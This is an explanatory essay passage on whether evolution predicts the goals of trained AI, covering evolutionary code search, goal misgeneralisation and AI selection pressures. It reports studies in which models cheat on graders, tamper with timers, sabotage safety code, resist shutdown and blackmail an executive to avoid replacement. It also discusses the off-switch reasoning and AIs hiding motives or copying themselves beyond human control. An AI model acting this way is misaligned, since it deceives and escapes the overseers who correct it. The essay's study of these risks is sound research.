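Language models developed the ability to learn from the text they are given, although their training rewarded them only for predicting the next word, because this ability improves their predictions. Even a model that had memorised all the grammar and history in the world would lack information about the characters in a novel it had never seen. It has to get that information from the opening pages to predict the later ones. In one simple mechanism, the model finds an earlier place where the current word occurred and raises the probability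 of whatever came next there. If a story has mentioned Captain Orlov once, the next "Captain" will probably be followed by "Orlov". Larger models do much more than this, but even this mechanism lets a model use a fact that wasn't in its training data.

The example of the novel is also a reply to Byrnes's point about the textbook. Knowing more does reduce the need to learn, but no amount of prior knowledge covers the particulars of a new document, so training on text rewards both knowledge and the ability to learn. Byrnes was right that the problem of building knowledge has to be solved twice. Gradient descent builds knowledge into the weights, and the trained model builds more in its activations by different means. But engineers had to solve the problem only once, because gradient descent found the second solution.

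So language models meet all three of his conditions, at least in form. A search found the learner, nobody designed its method, and the learner works with the search switched off. Byrnes partly anticipated this in an update to his essay. He conceded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a learning algorithm in a sense, but he didn't think it was the right kind to be sufficient for AGI. A model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, so he doubted that it could keep extending its knowledge without further training.

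That limit is much less restrictive than it was. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for instance, built on one another's findings, presumably with fixed weights. Agents that write notes can use more knowledge than fits in one context. They still have to find and read the right note each time, whereas a person who has practised something for a month no longer needs the instructions. Oak Lab and the companies that build language models disagree about whether notes can replace that kind of learning.

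### Breeding programs

Searches can also work on code instead of weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that mimics natural selection, with a language model to supply the variation and an evaluator to measure fitness. A person starts it with a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and a second program that scores solutions. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system then goes through these steps many times:

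1. Pick some of the better programs from a database and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask a language model to suggest changes to the code.
3. Run each new program and score it.
4. Return the best working programs to the database, while keeping some variety among them.

For the last step, AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into separate populations, or sort them into niches as quality-diversity algorithms do.

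Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres enough to recover 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It made a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini proposed the changes, so it slightly sped up the training of its successors.

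Researchers have since used the system to search for learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that the system found a new variant of regret minimisation that beat the best existing versions. Regret minimisation is the family of methods behind the strongest poker programs. The new variant is code, so people can read it and a compiler can speed it up, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a neural network that people have to study to work out what it does. Searching over code therefore avoids much of Byrnes's objection to inefficient black boxes. If the inner algorithm needs to sort a list, for example, the language model can write a call to a sorting function.

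The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to the agent that does the programming. Jenny Zhang, Clune and others described it in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, all of which run on the same language model but differ in the surrounding code, such as their tools for editing files. In each round:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers and those with few descendants.
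2. A language model reads the logs of tasks that the agent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The agent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included adding better editing tools and trying several solutions before choosing one. Versions of the system that kept only the latest agent, or that didn't let improved agents make the next improvements, did worse. The archive allowed mediocre agents to have excellent descendants, much as POET's easier courses prepared walkers for harder ones.

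Other groups soon built on these ideas. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, using models that anyone can download. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists EvoX, a system from March 2026 that its creators describe as "meta-evolution". In spring 2026, other researchers used AlphaEvolve itself to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

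### Mutations with foresight

These systems select programs as evolution does, but a language model writes the mutations, so they aren't blind. Suppose a program needs five particular characters inserted at a particular point. With 100 characters to choose from, a blind mutation at that point has one chance in ten billion of being correct. A language model may write the correction at the first attempt, because it was trained on millions of similar programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model is also given a record of what went wrong. Turing expected his human experimenter to beat evolution for the same reason.

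The success of these searches is therefore poor evidence about Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations. They take little compute because their mutations rely on knowledge from earlier work, first in writing the code on which the language model trained and then in training it. A search that started from random programs would have neither advantage.

People also decide what counts as success, and that can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of scientists and mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. Often they realised they had forgotten to state a constraint only when they saw the system's results. The method also needs a fast evaluator. It can test a scheduling program thousands of times in an afternoon, but a proposed learning algorithm for AGI might have to train for months before anyone knew whether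 it was better. Foresight in the mutations reduces the number of these trials, but not how long each one takes.

When trials are slow, researchers usually form hypotheses, run small tests and work out why something failed, rather than breeding candidates. Byrnes called this "the usual engineering approach". AI systems now do a growing part of this work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all kinds of research and development, not just the design of learning algorithms. If an AI eventually designs the learning algorithm for AGI this way, Byrnes will have been right that it would be designed on purpose, but wrong that a person would design it.

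## Does humans' departure from genetic fitness predict what trained agents will want?

Humans' departure from genetic fitness predicts very little in detail about what trained agents will want. Human evolution shows that a process can select for one result and still produce minds that want something else. It doesn't show how often this happens or how different those wants will be from the selected result, and evolution shaped human wants differently from how developers train AI. Experiments on AI systems now show similar failures directly, and some of the conditions that make them worse. Whether AI will have animal drives such as self-preservation is a separate dispute, because an AI might acquire them through selection, through reasoning or by imitating people.

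### From sugar to sucralose

The argument from human evolution has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People don't try to maximise their fitness. They pursue things that used to go with it, such as sweet food and sex, and they keep pursuing them when the connection breaks, as it does with artificial sweeteners and contraception.
3. AI training resembles natural selection, because it adjusts the inside of a system according to the results it produces.
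4. Training an AI towards a target may therefore produce an AI that wants something else, which merely went with the target during training.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They considered a training process that produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and used humans as one example. The system's goal can differ from the one used to score it in training, and it can still score perfectly as long as the same actions are best for both goals during training.

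Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, defended the second step with thought experiments. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does more for your fitness. In another, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse both offers, but someone who cared only about fitness would accept.

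Soares also separated this claim from a more controversial one, that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. People do love their children, but he thinks small differences between two goals grow when a powerful agent pursues one to an extreme.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares built a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around the same comparison. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Prehistoric people who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but this produced a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for energy. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might discover that it can drug people into expressing happiness. Or it might have acquired a stranger preference,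 as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book as claiming that knowing how a mind was selected or trained reveals little about what it will want in other conditions. This claim goes well beyond the fourth step. One example can prove that wants can depart from a training target, but not that they almost always will or that the departure will be disastrous.

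### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, rejects the first step. In the title of an essay that Byrnes cites in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he calls fitness "a measure of selection strength, not the selection target". For example, selection favoured dark peppered moths when soot covered the trees and pale ones when the air grew cleaner. Biologists can say that it favoured fitter moths throughout, but only because "fitter" means leaving more descendants. A breeder who lets only pale moths reproduce also raises their fitness, but nobody would say that the breeder is aiming at fitness.

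By this account, evolution selected people for particular traits, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and protecting them, and most people still have those traits. The traits that selection favours also keep changing, whereas developers can keep an AI's training target constant, so an AI may be more likely than an animal to keep the goal it was trained for.

The obvious reply is that the birds, unlike the breeder, had no preference about colour. Selection favoured each colour because it hid moths, so the description "whatever survives" covers both periods. But the second step doesn't depend on who is right, because it can be restated without the word "fitness", as the claim that the drives that gave people many surviving children in one setting give them fewer in another. Sotala's argument is more effective against the stronger claim that the human case shows wants becoming unrecognisable.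 Most people who use contraception still want children at some point, and they limit their families because they have always wanted other things as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent critique, replies that spreading one's genes consists of passing on traits. Selection doesn't reward an animal for packing extra copies of its DNA into each cell, because they produce no extra offspring. The correction is fair, so people's indifference to DNA molecules doesn't show that they depart from genetic fitness. Adoption is a better test of whether they do. Parents who love an adopted child as their own are acting on a drive that evolved because it usually helped relatives, even though it doesn't in this case.

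Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but this does not reassure him. He argues that if people feel no obligation to a process with no clear wishes, an AI might see that its trainers' wishes are muddled and feel no obligation to them either.

### Counting descendants

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the human case is a success. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. In his view, it doesn't matter that few people consciously pursue fitness, because evolution gave them several overlapping drives that worked.

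He also asks what the Earth would look like if intelligence usually destroyed the drive to reproduce. People could not belong to a species that had already died out this way, but they could have found the ruins of others, such as cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and nobody has. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because showing a pattern would take many intelligent species, and humans seem to be the only one to have built cities.

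In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace (2024) thinks that selection favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas and rocks at the bottom of a hill. Humanity might spread through the galaxy and last an immense time, which would be an astonishing success by that standard even if people have few children.

Readers of both essays objected that selection acts on the share of a population that carries a gene, not on the size of the population. A gene can spread while the population shrinks, just as defectors spread in the cooperation game described earlier even though everyone ended up worse off. Selection can even drive a species to extinction this way, so a large human population doesn't show that people are good at what selection favours.

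People are plainly not trying very hard to succeed by the relative measure. Byrnes says that if they were, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Cannell answers that selection will correct the problem, because genes for wanting children will spread if other drives stop leading people to reproduce. That could happen quickly. If women in one group had three children each and women elsewhere had 1.5, and daughters always followed their mothers, the first group would grow from 1% of the population to half in about seven generations. But this correction requires selection to continue after the failure. AI developers can retrain a system that wants the wrong thing only if they notice the problem and the system doesn't stop them.

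One reader of Grace's essay made a more important objection. Surviving and spreading through the galaxy are useful for almost any long-term goal, so it is not surprising that ambitious humans might do both, and an AI might too, whatever it wanted. But developers need an AI to keep goals that are less widely useful, such as respect for human decisions, and the success of the human species is little evidence of whether it would.

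### Two childhoods

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to the common description of human history as a system that trained in prehistoric Africa and then misbehaved in the modern world. He points out that no individual went from one environment to the other. A person born today learns from modern rewards and experiences from the start. The ancient hunter and the modern office worker are therefore two training runs of the same learning system on different data, and it is not surprising that they turned out differently.

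This is a strong objection to using the human case as evidence of how a finished AI will behave in a new setting. But modern and ancient people inherited nearly the same reward system, which selection shaped in the earlier environment. The human case can still show that a reward function tuned for one environment can produce unexpected wants in a learner who grows up in another.

Selection also had no opportunity to favour people who cared about genetic fitness, because nobody in prehistoric Africa had the idea of it. Hubinger and colleagues noted that early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so the genome would have had to supply the whole concept. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution's failure to give people this goal is "extremely weak evidence" that AI training will fail at a similar task. AI developers don't face the same difficulty, because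 they pretrain language models on millions of descriptions of honesty and kindness before training them to be honest or kind.

However, a model can have a concept without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. Similarly, it can learn to imitate a loyal friend without becoming one.

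They also think that one difference between evolution and AI training makes matters worse. The genome is small, so evolution had to find simple ways to make people act like good friends, and the simplest was often to make them really care about their friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns in a model's weights, so such a shortcut is less necessary. The model could instead learn when honesty is rewarded and when it isn't. The genomic bottleneck experiments described earlier offer slight support for this idea. The compressed networks that controlled a running animal avoided the odd tricks that ordinary ones learned, though running normally is very different from being honest.

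Other critics prefer a comparison with breeding. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues, in reply to the book, that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder can select for friendliness directly, inspect each generation and change the criteria when something goes wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point in 2022, when he imagined breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, it might not break down until their abilities were very far beyond those of current humans. Nobody has tried this, so the comparison with breeding can't settle what will happen to AI either, but it does show that the conclusion depends heavily on which kind of selection one has in mind.

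### Ev comes back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed lessons, but he thinks that a revised story can support some. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he imagines that a designer called Ev created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. Ev writes a learning algorithm for the brain and then a reward function. She makes injury painful so that people will avoid it, and she makes sweet food pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests groups of people in Africa, adjusts a few settings and leaves. When she comes back in 2025, she is surprised by much of what she sees:

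- Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo.
- People who dislike the drives she gave them use drugs to change them, such as Ozempic for hunger.
- The love of novelty that should have made people explore their surroundings keeps some of them indoors, exploring the worlds of video games.

Byrnes sees a trend of people inventing things, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl, that act on innate drives more directly than what came before. This is much like reward hacking, with Ev as the designer. But an individual doesn't always want whatever would be most rewarding. Byrnes doesn't want to take cocaine, for instance, though his brain would find it very rewarding.

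The story fits the "genome as code" analogy, with Ev as the programmers and each human life as a training run. It also avoids Pope's objection, because Ev's surprise doesn't depend on any one person having lived in both worlds. She is surprised because she could not foresee what the drives she designed would lead to, even though she understood them. Her animals usually surprise her only when something outside them changes, such as the climate, but people surprise her far more because they keep changing their own circumstances. Byrnes expects that an AI able to invent new technology would do the same.

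Byrnes calls it stupid to ask whether Ev is pleased with how humans turned out, since she is fictional. If people replaced their DNA with another molecule that did the same job, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on exactly what she had wanted, and either wish would have led her to the same original design. This removes much of the point of arguing over whether humans are a success. People who train an AI, however, have real wishes, and they will care whether a surprising result is one they wanted.

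A critic might say that Ev was not very bright, and that future programmers could predict such results. Byrnes hopes they could, but he notes that her mistakes look obvious only in hindsight, and that an AI may think of options its programmers never considered. He also doubts that testing would be enough, because he has watched people all his life and still can't predict what humanity will do in the distant future.

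He takes supervision more seriously, because programmers can keep watching an AI, while Ev was absent for 100,000 years. Some, including Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge, think supervision makes the problem much easier. They point out that saying what you want is usually easier than working out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that learned human preferences could apply them to plans that no person could have devised, and could ask when it was unsure. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects powerful AIs to work out many new things without a person checking each step.

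The story of Ev improves the comparison but adds no new data, because it still rests on the history of one species. It also applies best to an agent whose wants develop from a handwritten reward function. Developers of language models train them on a large body of human text before any reinforcement learning, and Ev had no way to give her people anything similar before they were born.

### A coin at the end of the level

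In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues put a trained agent in a new setting with its weights fixed, a test that Pope said human evolution did not provide. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

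They called this goal misgeneralisation, which means an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to gather every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use.

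These agents were tiny by today's standards, and nobody can say that they wanted anything in the way that people do. But the researchers could change one thing and run the experiment again, which is impossible with human history. When they put the coin in a random place in even a small share of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. If two goals always go together in training, the algorithm can't tell them apart, and a few examples that separate them can make a large difference.

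In *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a general reason to expect such results. RL reinforces the actions that precede a reward, but this doesn't require the agent to think about reward or want it. A Pac-Man program may learn to approach pellets, or to turn right at a certain junction, without representing points at all. Turner's argument counts against assuming either that an agent will want what its designers had in mind or that it will want reward for its own sake, so researchers have to test a trained agent to find out what it pursues.

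| Case | What the designer or selection favoured | What the learner pursued | What separated them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweet food | Energy | Sweetness | Artificial sweeteners |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Reaching the right-hand end | A coin in another place |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | More keys than chests |
| Coding tasks | Working programs | Passing the tests | Tests with loopholes |

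The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, whereas in the coding tasks the reward itself is wrong, since a program can pass the tests without working. Human evolution can look like either kind of failure. Eating sucralose is goal misgeneralisation if fitness is treated as the reward, but reward hacking if sweetness is. More varied training helps with goal misgeneralisation and better rewards help with reward hacking, so the analogy with evolution is a poor guide to what a developer should do.

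### Models that cheat on tests

By 2025, reward hacking was common in leading language models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that June that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could often see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a faster program, but instead it found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned that, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and o3 answered no each time.

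The model o3 could state the intended goal correctly and still pursue the score, so it was not simply confused about its instructions. An agent in CoinRun, by contrast, has no way to say which goal its designers meant.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether a habit of cheating spreads to other behaviour. They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as filling a poem with words that a crude grader would count. The models went on to cheat on new tasks, and they chose ignorant graders over knowledgeable ones. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave alarming answers on unrelated subjects. For example, it wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

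That experiment taught models to imitate cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used RL instead, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025:

1. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that reports success.
2. They trained it with RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones that they knew a model could cheat on.
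3. They waited for the model to learn to cheat, and then tested it on tasks that had nothing to do with cheating.

At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse on all the other tests. When asked to help with the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in them, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

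The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. This is likely because a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like a character who breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission does not.

Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect without reward hacking, in work published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or dangerous answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class.

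In these experiments, the researchers chose tasks or examples that would encourage bad behaviour, and the rates apply only to the models and questions tested. But the experiments show that what a model learns from a reward depends on how it interprets the situation. Changing a sentence or two of the instructions led to very different behaviour, even though the cheating and the reward were the same.

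### What is left for evolution to show

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares reasoning from evolution to estimating a current war's casualties from the average of past wars. The average might help before the war begins, but reports from the battlefield, even poor ones, are far more useful once they arrive. By that reasoning, comparisons with evolution may have been useful in 2005, when nobody had trained anything like a modern AI, but add almost nothing now.

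This is right for today's systems. According to the critique, evolution shows only that selecting for a result can produce something with other goals, and CoinRun demonstrates that more cleanly. No one could have predicted from human history that giving a model permission to cheat would make it behave better elsewhere, because nothing in evolution corresponds to telling an animal why it is getting a reward. One reader of the critique observed that the underlying argument never needed evolution. That argument is that good results in training don't reveal how a system achieves them, so they can't guarantee how it will behave in new conditions.

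The comparison with human evolution still has a small use. No experiment has yet followed an AI that spends years inventing new technology and transforming its surroundings. Human history is the only example of a learner doing this, and Ev's surprises are a reminder that such an AI's drives could lead somewhere unexpected. But we can't estimate a probability from one example, so people who use it to claim that disaster is nearly certain need other evidence.

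Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* cautions against general biological analogies and recommends only narrow ones. The critics object that the book uses evolution as a vivid warning about AI while conceding that evolution and AI training differ greatly.

### Would an AI want to survive?

Even if an AI doesn't want what its developers intended, it might not want anything that threatens people. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the desire to survive and dominate comes from natural selection, not from intelligence. Animals fear death because those that didn't left fewer descendants. In their view, a machine that nobody selected for survival would have no such instinct, and people who expect AI to seek power are projecting animal traits onto it.

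The standard reply is that an AI wouldn't need the instinct. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Boudry and Friederich summarise this argument in *The Selfish Machine* before setting it aside to discuss selection. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks left and could give up one of them to disable its off switch. Even if it has no fear of death and cares only about how many tasks it completes, it gains by disabling the switch whenever the chance that someone would otherwise use it right away is more than 1%.

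But the calculation assumes an agent that cares about all its future tasks. An agent that cares only about its current task gains much less from staying switched on. And if Turner is right, training may produce an agent that acts from a collection of habits and doesn't consider its future at all. Whether an AI wants to survive therefore depends on whether it pursues long-term goals. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't produce this wish, but the wish can arise without a survival instinct, as Omohundro argues.

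Language models may also pick up the wish to survive from people. Pretraining teaches them to predict text by writers who feared death, including many stories about machines that refuse to die. Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't cover this route, because a model with no evolutionary history can still imitate people who have one.

Experiments on shutdown show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also resisted. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, both Gemini and o3 stopped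 resisting. They concluded that the models had been trying to finish the job and were unsure which instruction mattered more.

That explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Palisade later found that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs even when the instructions told them not to. In another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. When the replacement would have a different goal, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Many models still blackmailed him, though less often, when the replacement would have the same goal. Omohundro's reasoning can't explain that, since being replaced wouldn't threaten the goal. The models could have been imitating fictional characters, or the behavior could be a poorly understood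 effect of training.

### Dogs, wolves and market competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that Zador and LeCun's premise is false because AIs will undergo natural selection. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions because they vary, companies and users copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Evolution usually produces selfish animals, and altruism spreads only in special circumstances, such as when it benefits relatives. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to have a similar effect on AIs. He thinks the ones that hand more decisions to the most effective AIs will beat their rivals, and that these AIs will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

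Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people often dies without leaving puppies. Under domestication, the breeder's wishes determine which traits spread. People decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so AI is currently a domesticated species. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild.

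They also list ways in which AI development is less Darwinian than it looks. Companies copy ideas from one another, so an AI system can inherit features from several lineages. Designers make large changes on purpose instead of waiting for small random ones. Competition doesn't always erode safety either. Aviation became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about crashes, regulators enforced standards and accidents ruined reputations. Nuclear power also became safer.

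Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the comparison with dogs doesn't show that AI will be safe. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. Breeders also get results they didn't choose, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Developers understand how neural networks work inside about as poorly as early breeders understood heredity. Engineers can list the ways an aircraft can fail, but a general AI could cause harm in far more ways than a regulator could write down.

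Whether an unwanted trait spreads depends largely on how often the people selecting systems detect it. Suppose that a tendency to manipulate users makes people copy a system 5% more often in each generation, and that testers catch and discard a share of the systems that have it. If they catch 20%, the trait multiplies by 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 per generation relative to its rivals and dies out. If they catch only 3%, it multiplies by about 1.02 and spreads. The threshold is a detection rate of just under 5%. Even at 3% detection, the trait would take about 250 generations to grow from 1% of systems to half, so a slow Darwinian build-up of selfishness seems unlikely while people choose every new model. A trait that gave a larger advantage would spread much faster.

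An AI that understood the selection process could hide its motives from the testers. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove, because an AI would need a selfish motive before it had a reason to hide one. That is a good answer to the claim that selection produces the motive, but it is much less reassuring about AI in general, because the motive could come from something other than selection. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to disguise its goals within a single training run, with no competition between generations.

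Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control and competed for computing power and money, those best at surviving and spreading would become more common, much as computer viruses would if they could mutate. Blind selection would take over, as it does again when house cats escape, choose their own mates and become feral. A very intelligent AI might instead plan its own successors, which would not be blind selection, but people would still have lost control. To keep AI domesticated, people have to decide which systems get copied.
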